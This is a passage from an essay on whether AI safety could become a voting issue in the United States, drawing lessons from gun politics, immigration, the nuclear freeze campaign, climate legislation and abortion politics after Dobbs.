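The model leaves out money, which Bouton and colleagues justified by noting that groups spent little on lobbying over these issues. Spending on gun lobbying, for instance, was about 2% of what finance and insurance companies spent on lobbying. That reasoning doesn't apply to AI, where a single industry super PAC had raised $125 million. A senator voting on AI rules would have to consider advertising that reaches people who don't care about the issue, and the model doesn't account for that advertising.

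### How gun owners became organized voters

*Firepower* (2021), by the political scientist Matthew Lacombe, describes how the NRA turned gun owners into a political force. Its members came to see owning a gun as part of who they were, and gun laws as threats aimed at people like them. Someone who thinks that way has a reason to write to a senator even about a bill that would hardly affect them.

The NRA was founded in 1871, and people could join for reasons that had little to do with politics, such as target shooting, safety courses and local clubs. New members received a magazine, by default *American Rifleman*. By 2012 the NRA had about 4 million members. Such an organization lasts through years when Congress considers no gun bills, and it can reach its members at once when a bill appears.

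Gun groups also made it easy to tell politicians apart. Gun Owners of America has tracked important votes in Congress since 1994 and states which way it wants legislators to vote. The NRA publishes ratings of politicians. A rating affects a vote in several steps:

1. The group decides which bills matter and tells legislators before the vote.
2. It records how each legislator voted.
3. It turns the record into a rating and sends the rating to members before the election.
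4. Members vote by the rating, without having to study the bills.
5. Legislators who know this take the rating into account the next time a bill comes up.

In the model, a rating raises the share of committed voters who know how a senator voted. Robison found that caring about an issue rarely leads people to learn where politicians stand on it.

The last step depends on members punishing legislators. According to *Firearm Safety in a Country of Arms*, conservative gun owners vote reliably for pro-gun Republicans and punish politicians who make even modest moves toward reform. A gun owner who would never vote for a Democrat can still threaten a Republican in a primary. The threat to Democratic senators comes from gun owners who might support either party.

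In *Disarmed: The Missing Movement for Gun Control in America* (2006), Kristin Goss, a political scientist at Duke University, argued that gun control advocates had struggled to "personalize the costs" of gun violence, meaning to make ordinary people feel that it threatened them. Gun owners could easily see what a new law might take away, while most supporters of the law didn't expect to be shot. Attention to gun control came in bursts, usually after a shooting or during debate on a bill, and then gun rights groups regained control of the issue.

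### The gap in activity has narrowed

Goss and Lacombe have since found that the old pattern no longer holds. They collected 5,179 letters about gun laws published between 1930 and 2019 in four newspapers: *The New York Times*, the *Chicago Tribune* and the main daily papers of Arizona and Georgia. Until the mid-2000s, letters favoring gun rights outnumbered letters favoring regulation by two or three to one. By about 2010, more letters favored regulation than gun rights.

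The quietest years show whether attention lasted. The three least active years of the 1970s and of the 1980s averaged 19 letters a year. That average rose to 60 in the 1990s, fell to 46 in the 2000s and reached 104 in the 2010s. Letters still jumped after notorious shootings, but they no longer fell back to their earlier level.

Editors choose which letters to print, so a change in their tastes could produce the same trend. But the trend appeared in all four newspapers, and surveys about contacting elected officials show a similar shift. In 1996, 6.9% of pro-gun people had contacted an official about guns in the past five years, compared with 4.0% of people who favored more control. In 2018, 6.3% of pro-gun people had done so in the past year, compared with 7.9% of people who favored more control.

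Goss and Lacombe attribute the change to repeated threats. Mass shootings became more frequent, and state legislatures kept loosening gun laws, which gave supporters of regulation something to oppose. The letters increased before new organizations formed and before the budgets of national gun control groups grew from about $12 million in 2010 to $162 million in 2019. This is good evidence that the groups didn't start the change, though they probably helped keep it going.

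Supporters of gun rights no longer always care more about the issue than supporters of regulation. Good Authority reports that Democrats are much more concerned about gun violence than Republicans are. This change has had some effect on legislation, since Goss and Lacombe think sustained activity by supporters of regulation was pivotal to the 2022 law.

Still, the law was modest, perhaps partly because of who the new activists are. Goss and Lacombe found that letters favoring gun control had become more hostile to Republicans, and they think that division between the parties kept people engaged. But a Republican can't lose the vote of someone who already votes against every Republican. The new activists can put pressure on Democrats, most of whom agree with them, but they have less influence over the Republicans whose votes a bill needs. Letters and phone calls are better evidence of how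 much people care than of how many would switch their votes.

### Immigration: opponents care more

Immigration shows a similar gap in how much each side cares. In 2020, for the first time since Gallup began asking in 1965, more Americans wanted immigration increased (34%) than decreased (28%). Yet *Do Anti-immigration Voters Care More?* (Kustov, 2023) found that people who wanted less immigration were more likely to call it the country's most important problem, by 27% to 16% in the 2016 American National Election Studies and by 17% to 12% in 2020.

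Multiplying the two sets of 2020 figures gives about 4% of Americans who wanted more immigration and called it the top problem, and about 5% who wanted less and called it the top problem. The second group was slightly larger even though more Americans overall favored an increase than a decrease.

The gap was larger in Britain. In 2015, 48% of Britons who wanted less immigration named it the most important issue, compared with 6% of those who wanted more. In a 2019 survey across the European Union, opponents of immigration were on average two to three times as likely as supporters to rank it among the most important issues.

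People who like immigration may not call it a "problem," so Kustov also used questions that avoided the word, such as how strongly people felt about immigration or how important it was to them personally. Opponents still cared more than supporters. The two groups were about equally interested in politics in general, so the difference was specific to immigration.

In June 2023 he repeated the comparison with 3,450 Americans, using Ryan and Ehlinger's question about whether there is a political issue a person cares about more than most others. Without prompting, 9% of people who wanted less immigration named immigration, compared with 4% of people who wanted more. But in the control group of an experiment, the two sides were about equally willing to sign a petition for their position.

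The experiment tested whether information could close the gap. Half of the respondents read one of several short texts about how legal immigration benefits the country and how current limits harm it. Supporters who read one rated the issue as more important but were no more willing to sign a petition. Advocates of AI safety could easily get the same result from a good explainer, which might raise the importance people give the issue without leading them to do more about it.

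Extra attention to immigration also tends to help the side that already cares more. *Immigration and Radical Right Voting* (Schrijver, Lubbers and Sipma, 2026) found that prioritizing the issue made people more likely to vote for the radical right, and that the effect was somewhat stronger among people with stronger anti-immigrant attitudes. People with such attitudes could still vote for those parties without ranking immigration highly.

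A likely reason for the gap is that people respond more to a threat than to an opportunity. If so, the case for AI safety has an advantage over the case for faster AI development because it is about preventing harm. But the gun debate shows that a threat has to feel personal, and most supporters of AI rules are probably like supporters of background checks in the 1990s, who agreed with the policy but didn't expect the harm to happen to them soon.

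### What an AI safety public would need

Large majorities favor stricter AI rules and few people rank the issue highly, so opinion on AI safety looks more like opinion on gun control than opinion on gun rights. For AI safety to gain the kind of influence gun owners have had, some of its supporters would need to become much more committed. An observer could look for each of the following:

| Feature | How gun owners show it | How to detect it for AI safety |
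|---|---|---|
| Supporters act on their opinion | They write to officials and give money more often than supporters of gun permits | Ask people for and against stricter AI rules what they have done about it, and compare the shares |
| They have a reason to stay involved | Clubs, a magazine and a shared identity | Count paying members, how many renew, and how many local groups still meet after a quiet year |
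| They can tell legislators apart | Ratings and lists of important votes | Ask members how their representative voted, and check the answers |
| They punish people they otherwise support | Republicans fear pro-gun voters in primaries | Compare legislators who opposed a safety bill with similar colleagues who backed it, especially in primaries |
| They live where seats are in doubt | Democratic senators shift in states with a middling number of gun magazine subscribers | Map members per 1,000 residents against close states and districts |
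| Few voters are as committed to the other side | Supporters of gun control used to be less active | Ask whether people who want looser AI rules write, give money and switch votes |

The easiest question to start with is what actions people have taken, which has a benchmark from 2011. That year, opponents of gun permits who had both written to an official and given money made up about 5.6% of the public. A similar share of voters, 6%, put AI among their top two issues in the June 2026 poll, but that only required choosing an answer in a survey. The question about AI should ask what people have done to prevent severe harm from it, or it will also count everyone who has signed a petition against a local data center.

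Lasting involvement is probably the hardest feature for the AI safety movement to develop, because its supporters have no shared possession or hobby to keep them together. A union or a parents' association could provide regular meetings and a sense of belonging, but its members might care mostly about other problems with AI.

Activity during quiet periods would be a better sign of lasting attention than activity after an alarming event. *Firearm Safety in a Country of Arms* reports that interest in gun reform peaks in the four days after a mass shooting and then fades. An observer could use Goss and Lacombe's method to count letters, calls or donations about severe AI risk in the three quietest months of each year. If that count rises from one year to the next, attention is lasting. If only the peaks get higher, supporters are probably reacting to the news, as they did on guns for most of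 the twentieth century.

The strongest evidence would be legislators changing their votes as an election approaches, but it would also take the longest to collect. Bouton and colleagues had 15 gun votes over 18 years and still got imprecise results. Until Congress has voted on AI safety many times, observers would have to rely on weaker evidence, such as legislators changing their position after a colleague loses a primary over the issue.

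## Climate change and the nuclear freeze: wide concern about a distant danger

The early-1980s campaign to freeze nuclear weapons and the much longer campaign for climate policy are the closest precedents for AI safety, because most people who fear nuclear war, climate change or advanced AI can't point to anything they have lost to it so far. Gun owners, by contrast, can say exactly what a new law would take from them. Most Americans agreed with the nuclear freeze and climate activists, but few made either issue their main reason for choosing a candidate.

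### What the freeze campaign asked for

In April 1980 Randall Forsberg, an American defense researcher, published a four-page "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race." It proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Some peace groups had been asking the United States to stop on its own. According to Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, Forsberg told them that most Americans would agree to a halt if it applied to both countries.

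The freeze was an "easy" issue in Carmines and Stimson's sense, because voters could have an opinion on it without knowing anything about warheads. Forsberg planned to win over peace groups first, then major interest groups, then the general public, and to enter electoral politics last. Local activists moved faster and put the freeze on the ballot in western Massachusetts in November 1980, where 59 of 62 towns approved it. According to Maar's *A Force to be Reckoned With*, the freeze won in 30 of the 33 participating communities carried by Ronald Reagan, who won the presidency that day.

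Reagan's first year in office probably helped the freeze campaign more than anything its organizers did. He pursued new missiles and bombers, and members of his administration talked openly about fighting and winning a nuclear war. In a March 1982 Newsweek poll, 60% of respondents favored a freeze, although 43% had not heard of the campaign. On June 12, nearly a million people gathered in New York to support a freeze, in the largest political rally the country had seen.

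### The 1982 ballot measures

Wisconsin voters approved the freeze in September 1982. In November, nine more states, the District of Columbia and dozens of cities and counties voted on it. These places held about a third of the national electorate. About 18 million people voted on the freeze that fall, and 60% voted yes, according to Nuclear Watch New Mexico, an antinuclear group. In New Jersey, 66% voted in favor, according to Ballotpedia's *New Jersey Public Question No. 1 (1982)*. According to Ballotpedia's *1982 ballot measures*, California approved the freeze by 52% to 48%, and Arizona was the only state to reject it, by 55% to 45%.

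Voters gave up nothing by supporting a nuclear freeze. California's Proposition 12 only required the governor to send federal officials a letter proposing one, and New Jersey's question suggested spending the savings on tax cuts and human services. The results therefore show how widely people agreed with the freeze, but not how much they cared about it.

On the same day, Californians elected Pete Wilson, a Republican who opposed Proposition 12, to the US Senate, so many voters probably backed both him and the measure. Voters also rejected new handgun rules by 63% to 37%, after gun supporters ran a $5 million campaign against them, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *A strong vote for nuclear freeze* (1982).

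### What Congress did with it

In 1982, the House replaced a freeze resolution with a weaker text by two votes, 204 to 202 (Voteview, *97th Congress > House > Vote 590*). On May 4, 1983, a newly elected House passed a freeze resolution by 278 to 149 (Voteview, *98th Congress > House > Vote 83*).

The election explains only part of that change. The freeze gained 76 votes between the two roll calls, but Democrats gained only 26 seats in the midterms, so many of the new yes votes must have come from members who were already in the House.

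The 1983 resolution was also easier to support. It was not binding and left American and Soviet negotiators to decide "when and how" to freeze. Reagan's supporters had added a clause that would end any freeze unless arms reductions followed within a set time, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Symbolic freeze vote tied to arms cuts*. Reagan still rejected it the next day. Within weeks, Congress approved money for the MX, a new missile with ten warheads. That October the Senate voted 58 to 40 to set a freeze proposal aside, according to Voteview's *98th Congress > Senate > Vote 317*.

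In 1982 the Federation of American Scientists thought the freeze might become a "nuclear right to life movement," whose supporters would punish legislators as reliably as opponents of abortion did. If House members had believed that, they would have seen voting for the MX missile as politically risky. Maar argues that politicians used the freeze's popularity to win elections and then weakened the resolution. Candidates could do the same with "AI guardrails," since most voters support them but few could define the term.

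### Reagan's landslide

The White House took the threat to Reagan's re-election seriously. Robert McFarlane, later Reagan's national security adviser, led a group of officials from several departments who worked against the freeze. Years later, he told the historian Lawrence Wittner that they had seen it as potentially "a serious partisan political threat." An anonymous memo from December 1982 warned of heavy losses among Catholic voters, whose bishops were criticizing the arms race.

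In November 1984 Reagan won 525 electoral votes to Walter Mondale's 13, and the popular vote by about 18 points. ABC News exit polls found that 16% of voters had the nuclear freeze on their minds and that two-thirds of them backed Mondale, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Voter mix is key to Reagan win* (1984). Abortion was very important to about 15% of voters, two-thirds of whom backed Reagan.

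By this measure the freeze mattered to about as many voters as abortion did, but it could not have changed the result. The freeze voters who backed Reagan were about 5% of the electorate. If all of them had switched to Mondale, the margin would have narrowed by about 11 points, and Reagan would still have won by 7. Many of the other freeze voters would have voted for Mondale anyway.

Several things worked against the issue. Half of all voters said they were better off than four years earlier, and 84% of them voted for Reagan. Mondale never made arms control a defining issue of his campaign, and Maar describes the Democrats as lukewarm about the freeze even though it was in their platform. In March 1983, Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, a shield against nuclear missiles, which gave him his own answer to the fear of nuclear war. That September, the Soviet Union shot down a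 Korean airliner, which made it harder to argue that the Soviets could be trusted to keep an agreement.

### Whether the movement changed policy anyway

Historians disagree about whether the campaign influenced arms control despite losing in 1984. Wittner thinks it did. In April 1982, weeks after two senators announced a freeze resolution, Reagan began saying publicly that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought." In the fall of 1983, during large protests in the United States and Europe, he told his secretary of state that he might propose eliminating all nuclear weapons. Wittner also credits Western peace activists with influencing Mikhail Gorbachev, who became the Soviet leader in 1985 and agreed to large cuts.

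Others credit Reagan's policies or his own beliefs. President George H. W. Bush said in 1992, "We said 'peace through strength,' and it worked." Wittner disputes this claim in *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*, citing former Soviet leaders who denied that American military might had intimidated them. Some biographers argue that Reagan had always hated nuclear weapons and would have tried to abolish them without any pressure.

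The evidence is strongest that the freeze movement changed what the Reagan administration said. Maar found White House memos in the Reagan Library that recommended adopting the language of the freeze to win over part of the movement. Protest also had some influence on the administration's early offers to the Soviets. In 1981 it proposed canceling new American missiles in Europe if the Soviets scrapped theirs. According to History News Network, a State Department official told an activist that the idea had come from protesters' banners. But the protesters were European, and the proposal was meant to weaken their case.

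The evidence that the freeze campaign influenced the treaties is weaker. The United States and the Soviet Union signed them in 1987 and 1991, after the campaign had faded and Gorbachev had come to power. His arrival could explain the treaties even if the American movement had no effect.

*Domestic Sources of Preferences for Arms Cooperation* (Knopf, 1998) used statistics and case studies to examine when the United States sought strategic arms talks during the Cold War, and found that protest against nuclear weapons was a significant source of those decisions. Some doubt remains, because protests tend to grow when the danger of war does, and that danger could itself push a government to negotiate. Still, the freeze movement probably affected policy through politicians who feared losing votes, even though those losses did not happen.

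### How climate change ranks with voters

The freeze campaign had less than five years to influence a presidential election, but climate change has followed the same pattern over more than thirty years as a national political issue.

In April 2026, 78% of voters said fighting climate change was important (Napolitan News Service, 2026). That month, 58% of registered voters preferred a candidate who supports action on global warming, and 14% preferred one who opposes it (Leiserowitz, Kotcher et al., *Climate Change in the American Mind*, 2026).

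In a November 2025 round of the same survey, Leiserowitz, Kotcher and colleagues (2025) asked 990 registered voters how important each of 25 issues was to their vote for Congress. Global warming came 24th, with 35% calling it "very important." When respondents then chose the most important of the issues they had rated highest, only 1% chose global warming, while 18% chose protecting democracy and 16% the cost of living.

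Voters' answers about AI are similar on questions of roughly the same kind:

| What pollsters asked | Climate change | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Rate each issue's importance to your vote | 35% "very important" (Leiserowitz and colleagues, November 2025) | 35% among the most important (AP-NORC, October 2026) |
| Choose one issue | 1% (Leiserowitz and colleagues, November 2025) | 1% (Echelon Insights, June 2026) |
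| Prefer candidates who support action, or stricter AI guardrails | 58% (Leiserowitz and colleagues, April 2026) | 71% (Quinnipiac, September 2026) |
| Want more from the government | 87% of Democrats, 31% of Republicans (Pew, March 2026) | 80% of Democrats, 58% of Republicans (Annenberg, 2026) |

The wording differs too much for small gaps to matter, but the last row shows a large one. Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026) reports that the parties have been at least 51 points apart on climate policy throughout the decade Pew has asked about it. On AI, they are 22 points apart.

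Hearing about global warming for years hasn't made it a higher priority for voters. The share of registered voters who called it very important to their vote fell from 43% in 2020 to 39% in 2022 and 2024, and to 35% in November 2025.

Climate looks like a much bigger voting issue in some polls. In April 2026, 31% of registered voters said they would only vote for a congressional candidate who supported more renewable energy. But the share was 62% among liberal Democrats, who rarely have to choose between that position and their party. Among Republicans, 76% said that a candidate's position on renewable energy wouldn't decide their vote.

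### Did climate change decide the 2020 election?

*Climate change opinion and recent presidential elections* (2024), a report by the environmental scientist Matthew Burgess and colleagues, concluded that it probably did. The researchers worked in four steps:

1. They took survey data on thousands of voters in 2016 and 2020, including how people voted, their demographics and their opinions on 22 issues. One question asked people to rate the importance of climate change from "unimportant" to "very important."
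2. They estimated how well climate opinion predicted a person's vote after accounting for the other answers. They did this with two methods: logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of voting for a candidate, and probability forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees.
3. They projected what the 2020 popular vote would have been if voters had felt differently about the parties' positions on climate.
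4. They put the result into a model of the Electoral College, the state-by-state system that chooses the president.

By one estimate, climate opinion moved the national margin toward Joe Biden by 3 points or more in 2020. Biden won the popular vote by about 4.5 points, but he won Wisconsin by only 0.6 points and Georgia by 0.2. Hillary Clinton won the popular vote by 2 points in 2016 and lost the presidency, so Biden would probably have lost if his margin had been 3 points smaller.

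The result surprised Burgess at first, according to Anthropocene Magazine's *Climate concerns are driving small but pivotal shifts in voting choices* (2024), because fewer than 5% of Americans call climate their top issue. Moving the margin by 3 points requires 1.5% of all voters to switch. If they all came from that 5%, at least three in ten people in that group would have switched, which is hard to believe because the group leans heavily Democratic. But 67% of voters rated climate change somewhat or very important in 2020, and only one in 45 of those voters would have had to switch. If Burgess and colleagues are right, climate change was a minor consideration for many voters, which a question about their most important issue can't measure.

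The study can't show why climate opinion mattered. Burgess (2024) offers three guesses in *Putting climate on the ballot*: the election was so close that a small effect was enough; moderate voters may doubt the general judgment of candidates who deny climate change; and some voters may connect climate with issues they rank higher, such as health and the economy.

The size of the estimate is also doubtful, because people who care about climate change differ from other voters in other ways. Biden led by 75 points among those who rated it "very important," according to The Jerusalem Post. Some of them surely cared about climate because they were Democrats and had heard their party's leaders talk about it, and the method would count part of their party loyalty as an effect of climate opinion. Most of the effects on votes in Krosnick's study lost statistical significance once he controlled for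 party and similar differences. Trust in scientists could also have affected both climate opinion and votes in the first year of the Covid-19 pandemic.

The change since 2016 has the same problem. Among voters who rated climate change important, support for the Democratic candidate rose from 69% to 77%, but this could be because the issue drew people to the Democrats or because Democrats became more concerned about it. The 3 points are better treated as an upper estimate.

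Even an effect of that size doesn't always change who wins. Burgess and colleagues found that climate opinion also helped Democrats in 2016, when they lost. After Democrats lost in 2024, Guided Civic Revival's *Climate change did not cost Democrats the 2024 election* argued that voters still preferred them on climate change, although most ranked affordability higher.

### Wind turbines in Ontario

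Climate policy can also lose votes, and researchers have measured those losses more convincingly. In 2009 the Liberal government of Ontario, Canada, passed a law to expand renewable energy, which took decisions about where to build wind turbines away from local councils. Companies mostly built where the wind was strong, and residents had little say. In *Electoral Backlash against Climate Policy*, Stokes (2016) used this as a natural experiment, comparing places that got turbines with similar places that didn't.

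The governing party lost between 4 and 10 percent of its vote share in areas with turbines, according to Stokes's summary, *Governments who push popular climate policies can be punished* (2015). The effect extended about three kilometers from the turbines. Residents punished the provincial government, which was responsible for the policy, but not the federal Liberals.

Most Ontarians supported wind power, but those who gained from it didn't reward the government in the same way. Suppose that a wind farm costs 500 nearby households $2,000 each a year in lower property values and lost quiet, and gives 5 million households cleaner air worth $1 each. The total benefit is $5 million and the total cost $1 million, so the project is worth building. But few people would change their vote over $1, and some would over $2,000. If 150 of the nearby households vote against the government and nobody else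 changes their vote, a project that benefits the public loses votes. (These figures are illustrative.)

Opponents are also more likely to know about the policy's effects. Someone who sees a turbine from the kitchen window knows what the policy did and can find out who approved it, while someone breathing slightly cleaner air doesn't notice. The people harmed also live near each other, so they can easily organize. In the vote formula, local opponents have a high K and a high S, while supporters have a high P only if pollsters don't ask them to choose between issues.

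Local benefits can reverse the result. In the United States, Democratic candidates have tended to gain votes where companies built wind turbines, perhaps because the turbines brought rent to landowners and tax revenue to counties.

### How a climate law passed without a climate majority

In August 2022 Congress passed the Inflation Reduction Act, the largest climate law in American history. It committed about $370 billion to energy and climate over ten years, mostly through tax credits for things like wind farms, battery factories and electric cars. No Republican in either chamber voted for it. The Senate split 50 to 50, and Vice President Kamala Harris broke the tie.

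The law passed because of who cared about climate and who held power, though voters overall hadn't made it a top priority. University of Colorado Boulder's *Why only some voters have climate change on the brain this November* (2022) found that about half of registered voters that fall called climate at least very important to their vote for Congress. But fewer than 5% named it as the country's most important problem in Gallup polls in 2023 and 2024.

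Democratic activists cared far more about climate change than the average voter. In November 2018 the Sunrise Movement, a group of young climate activists, occupied the office of Nancy Pelosi, who was about to become Speaker of the House. Candidates for the 2020 Democratic nomination then competed over the size of their climate plans. They needed the votes of liberal Democrats, the support of environmental groups and the money of donors who put climate first. Biden won with a promise to spend about $2 trillion, and by then no leading Democrat wanted to be seen as weak on the issue.

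That commitment became law only because the party had a rare opportunity. In 2021 and 2022 Democrats held the White House, the House and exactly half the Senate. They used reconciliation, a procedure that lets budget bills pass the Senate with a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes, but they still needed the vote of every Democratic senator. Joe Manchin of West Virginia, a coal state, used that leverage to remove a program that would have penalized utilities for switching to clean power too slowly.

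The remaining provisions mostly avoided the problem Stokes found in Ontario. Companies and buyers received tax credits, and much of the money came from a minimum tax on very large corporations and lower payments to drug companies. A 2009 bill that would have put a price on carbon emissions passed the House, but the Senate never voted on it, even though Democrats had more senators then than in 2022.

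Advocates of AI safety could try to copy parts of this. Even if most voters don't rank an issue highly, a small number of activists and donors can persuade a party's presidential candidates to make promises, and the party can carry them out if it wins full control of the government. But reconciliation covers only provisions that change federal spending or revenue. Congress could probably use it to fund a government laboratory that tests AI models, or to tax AI companies. A rule requiring companies to pass a test before releasing a model would probably still need 60 Senate votes.

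### The repeal in 2025

The law was easy to undo because it relied on one party. In January 2025 President Trump began withdrawing the United States from the Paris Agreement, the international treaty on cutting emissions. In July he signed a budget law that, like the earlier law, had passed through reconciliation with a vice president's tie-breaking vote. It ended the credits for electric cars and home solar panels within months and phased out those for wind and solar farms early. Credits for nuclear power and battery storage mostly survived.

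Many supporters of the 2022 law had expected it to be protected by the new investment it brought, much of which went to Republican districts. In March 2025, 21 House Republicans signed a letter defending the energy credits. Only two House Republicans voted against the final budget law, so at least 19 of the signers voted for it. The letter may have helped save some credits, but investment in their districts wasn't enough to make most of the signers vote against the president.

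Most voters opposed weakening climate policy, but the issue did not become more important to their vote. In the November 2025 survey, 64% of registered voters opposed leaving the Paris Agreement and 65% opposed banning new offshore wind farms, but slightly fewer than in 2024 called global warming very important to their vote. The share who would vote only for a candidate who favors more renewable energy was 28% that month and 31% the following April, a change within the margin of error.

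The legislators who repealed the credits had little reason to worry about angry voters. Only 8% of Republicans called global warming very important to their vote. Among Democrats 61% did, but few of them would have voted for a Republican anyway. Republicans lost the House the following year, but voters mostly complained about prices and the war with Iran, so the defeat is not evidence of a climate backlash.

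### Who pays, how visible the harm is, and when it comes

AI safety resembles the freeze on some points and climate change on others:

| | Nuclear freeze | Climate change | AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who would pay for the policy | Weapons makers and their workers | Fuel producers, energy users and people near new projects | Mainly a few AI companies and their investors |
| How visible the harm is | People had seen photographs of Hiroshima but never a nuclear war | People see heat waves, storms and higher bills | People have seen small incidents but no catastrophe |
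| When the harm would come | Any day, with less than an hour's warning | Now, but the worst is decades away | Experts disagree, from a few years to never |

AI safety is closer to the nuclear freeze than to climate policy in the burden it would place on voters. A testing requirement would not put a wind turbine near anyone's house, so it is unlikely to cause a backlash like Ontario's. Opposition would come from companies, which can spend heavily on campaigns but have few employees to vote. People who live near data centers do bear a local burden from AI, and the 2026 ballot measures showed that their anger is directed at the industry, but blocking a data center doesn't make any AI model safer.

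The argument that hurt the freeze most also applies to AI. Reagan said that a freeze would lock in a Soviet advantage, and opponents of AI rules say that such rules would let China get ahead. Forsberg's answer was to ask both countries to stop, which made the policy popular but dependent on a rival that Americans didn't trust. Demanding rules only for American companies avoids that problem, but opponents can then accuse advocates of weakening their own country.

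Making the harm more visible might help less than advocates expect. In April 2026, 67% of registered voters thought global warming was affecting the cost of living in the United States, but few based their vote on it. In November 1983, nearly 100 million people watched *The Day After*, a television film about nuclear war set in Kansas, and a year later Reagan won re-election with 49 states.

How soon people expect the danger may matter more. Nuclear war seemed possible at any moment, and within five years of Forsberg's proposal the freeze was on the minds of 16% of voters. Climate change has been publicly debated for decades, but only 1% of voters call it their most important issue. If people come to believe that an AI catastrophe could happen within a few years, the issue could rise as quickly as the freeze did. It could also fade as quickly. Media coverage of the freeze fell sharply after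 1983, and the campaign had largely disappeared from view by the end of the decade.

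## Whether an event could make AI safety a voting priority

The nuclear freeze campaign grew quickly while war seemed close, and many people expect an AI disaster to build support for AI safety in the same way. Most voters already favor stricter AI rules, so a bad enough incident might turn that agreement into votes. Jain compared AI with abortion, saying polls hadn't shown how much overturning *Roe v. Wade* would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court did it. He also said it was too soon to know how AI would affect politics.

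An event could make AI safety a voting priority only if it led voters to rank the issue higher as well as worry about it more, the change lasted until an election, and voters connected the issue with a choice between candidates.

### Why attention rises and fades

The economist Anthony Downs gave the best-known account of fading attention in a 1972 essay, "Up and Down with Ecology," which Thingfinder's *Issue-attention cycle* (2018) quotes at length. He argued that public alarm follows a cycle of its own and often has little to do with whether the problem is getting worse. The cycle has five stages:

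1. The problem exists and some experts are alarmed, but the public pays little attention.
2. Dramatic events alarm the public, which is also confident that the government can solve the problem quickly.
3. People realize that a solution would be expensive, and that many of them benefit from whatever causes the problem. Drivers want less smog, for example, but they also want their cars.
4. Interest declines. Some people get discouraged, some avoid a subject that frightens them and some get bored. By then another issue has usually reached the second stage.
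5. The issue stays in the background and occasionally revives. Agencies and programs created during the alarm usually survive.

Downs thought a problem was likely to go through this cycle if most people didn't suffer from it directly, its causes benefited a majority or a powerful minority, and it wasn't exciting in itself or had stopped being so. AI safety meets the first two conditions. Few people have suffered from a severe AI incident, and by February 2026 about 63% of Americans had used AI, according to YouGov (2026). It doesn't meet the third yet, because AI agents breaking into a company make an exciting story, though people may lose interest after the first few break-ins.

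Later studies support parts of his account. *Resources*, the magazine of an environmental policy think tank, reviewed polls from the following decade and found that Americans still supported environmental protection but had largely stopped naming pollution as one of the country's biggest problems. The issue remained a concern but was no longer a priority. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) found that the government's organizational activity on an issue peaks when public concern is highest or just afterward. A short burst of attention can therefore have a lasting effect, even if it ends before the next election.

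News coverage speeds up the decline. The political scientist Danny Hayes, quoted in Washington Monthly, said that a shooting brings a surge of stories, after which journalists move on unless new events hold their attention. He added that they struggle to build a compelling story around agreement. If so, the broad agreement between Republican and Democratic voters on AI rules could make the subject fade from the news faster.

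In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland defined a focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, harms a particular place or group, and becomes known to the public and policymakers at about the same time. An event that did little damage can also count if it revealed that something worse could happen, so a near miss with an AI system could qualify.

Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, studied how natural disasters and industrial accidents affect policy debate. Most of these events changed which issues dominated discussion among the people who worked on a policy, and some led interest groups to mobilize. Groups often tried to expand or contain the issue after an event, and the outcome depended on the kind of event and on who was already active in the field. An event therefore helps a cause more when organizations are already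 prepared to explain it. After an AI incident, safety advocates would present it as a warning of what was coming, while companies would call it a mistake they had already fixed.

### Abortion after June 2022

On June 24, 2022, in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*, the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion that it had recognized in *Roe v. Wade* in 1973. About a dozen states soon banned the procedure.

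The share of registered voters who told Pew Research Center that abortion was very important to their vote for Congress rose from 43% in March to 56% in August. It rose from 46% to 71% among people who backed Democratic candidates, but only from 40% to 41% among people who backed Republicans. Opinion on abortion itself barely changed. In March, 61% of adults wanted it legal in all or most cases, and in July 62% did. The ruling mostly made people care more about a view they already held, which is what advocates hope an AI disaster would do.

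In the exit poll for the 2022 midterms, 27% of voters chose abortion as the issue that mattered most to them, just behind inflation at 31%. About three-quarters of the 27% voted for Democrats, but most would have done so anyway. Republicans gained only nine House seats, compared with the 40 that the president's party lost in 2018 and the 63 it lost in 2010. *Inflation in 2022 did not affect congressional voting, but abortion did*, a paper by the political scientists Diana Mutz and Edward Mansfield, is based on surveys of the same people in 2020 and 2022. There is no agreed estimate of how many seats the issue changed.

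Its effect also seems to have varied by state. Democrats did well in Michigan and Pennsylvania, where the next governor could decide whether abortion stayed legal, but lost House seats in New York, where its legality wasn't in doubt. Crime was also a bigger issue in New York, so abortion is only part of the explanation.

Ballot measures on abortion gave the clearest results. In August 2022, Kansas voted 59% to 41% against an amendment that would have removed abortion rights from the state constitution, although Donald Trump had carried the state by about 15 points in 2020. The side favoring abortion rights won all six state votes that year, and Ohio's in 2023. In November 2024 it won in seven of the ten states that voted. It lost in Florida with 57% of the vote because the state required 60%.

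Abortion helped Democratic candidates less in 2024. Trump won four of the seven states that approved abortion rights that day, including Missouri, which he carried by 18 points. In the exit poll, 14% of voters called abortion their most important issue, down from 27%. That drop overstates the decline in concern, because the 2024 list of issues included the state of democracy, which 34% of voters chose, most of them Democrats. Pew found in September 2024 that 51% of registered voters called abortion very important to their vote, up from 43% before the ruling.

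Abortion thus remained a high priority but won Democrats fewer votes. Trump said he would leave the question to the states and would not sign a national ban, which blurred the difference between the candidates. Voters in states with an abortion measure could also vote to protect abortion and still vote for Trump.

Three things probably kept abortion important to voters for more than two years. The loss was personal, because women in many states could no longer get care that had been legal the month before, and each new ban or medical emergency produced another news story. Voters could tell who was responsible, since Trump had appointed three of the justices who overturned *Roe* and Republican legislatures had passed the bans. And voters could do something about it, for example by supporting a ballot measure or electing a governor or judge. In April 2023, Janet Protasiewicz won a seat on Wisconsin's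 Supreme Court by 11 points after a campaign in which abortion was a leading issue.

Organizations also mattered. Groups on both sides had spent about fifty years recruiting members and raising money, so they could begin campaigning the day the Court ruled.

### Three Mile Island

A technological accident is a closer comparison for AI. On March 28, 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down after equipment failed and operators misread what was happening. For several days nobody could be sure how the accident would end, and well over 100,000 people left the area. Very little radiation escaped, and researchers have found no clear harm to residents' health.

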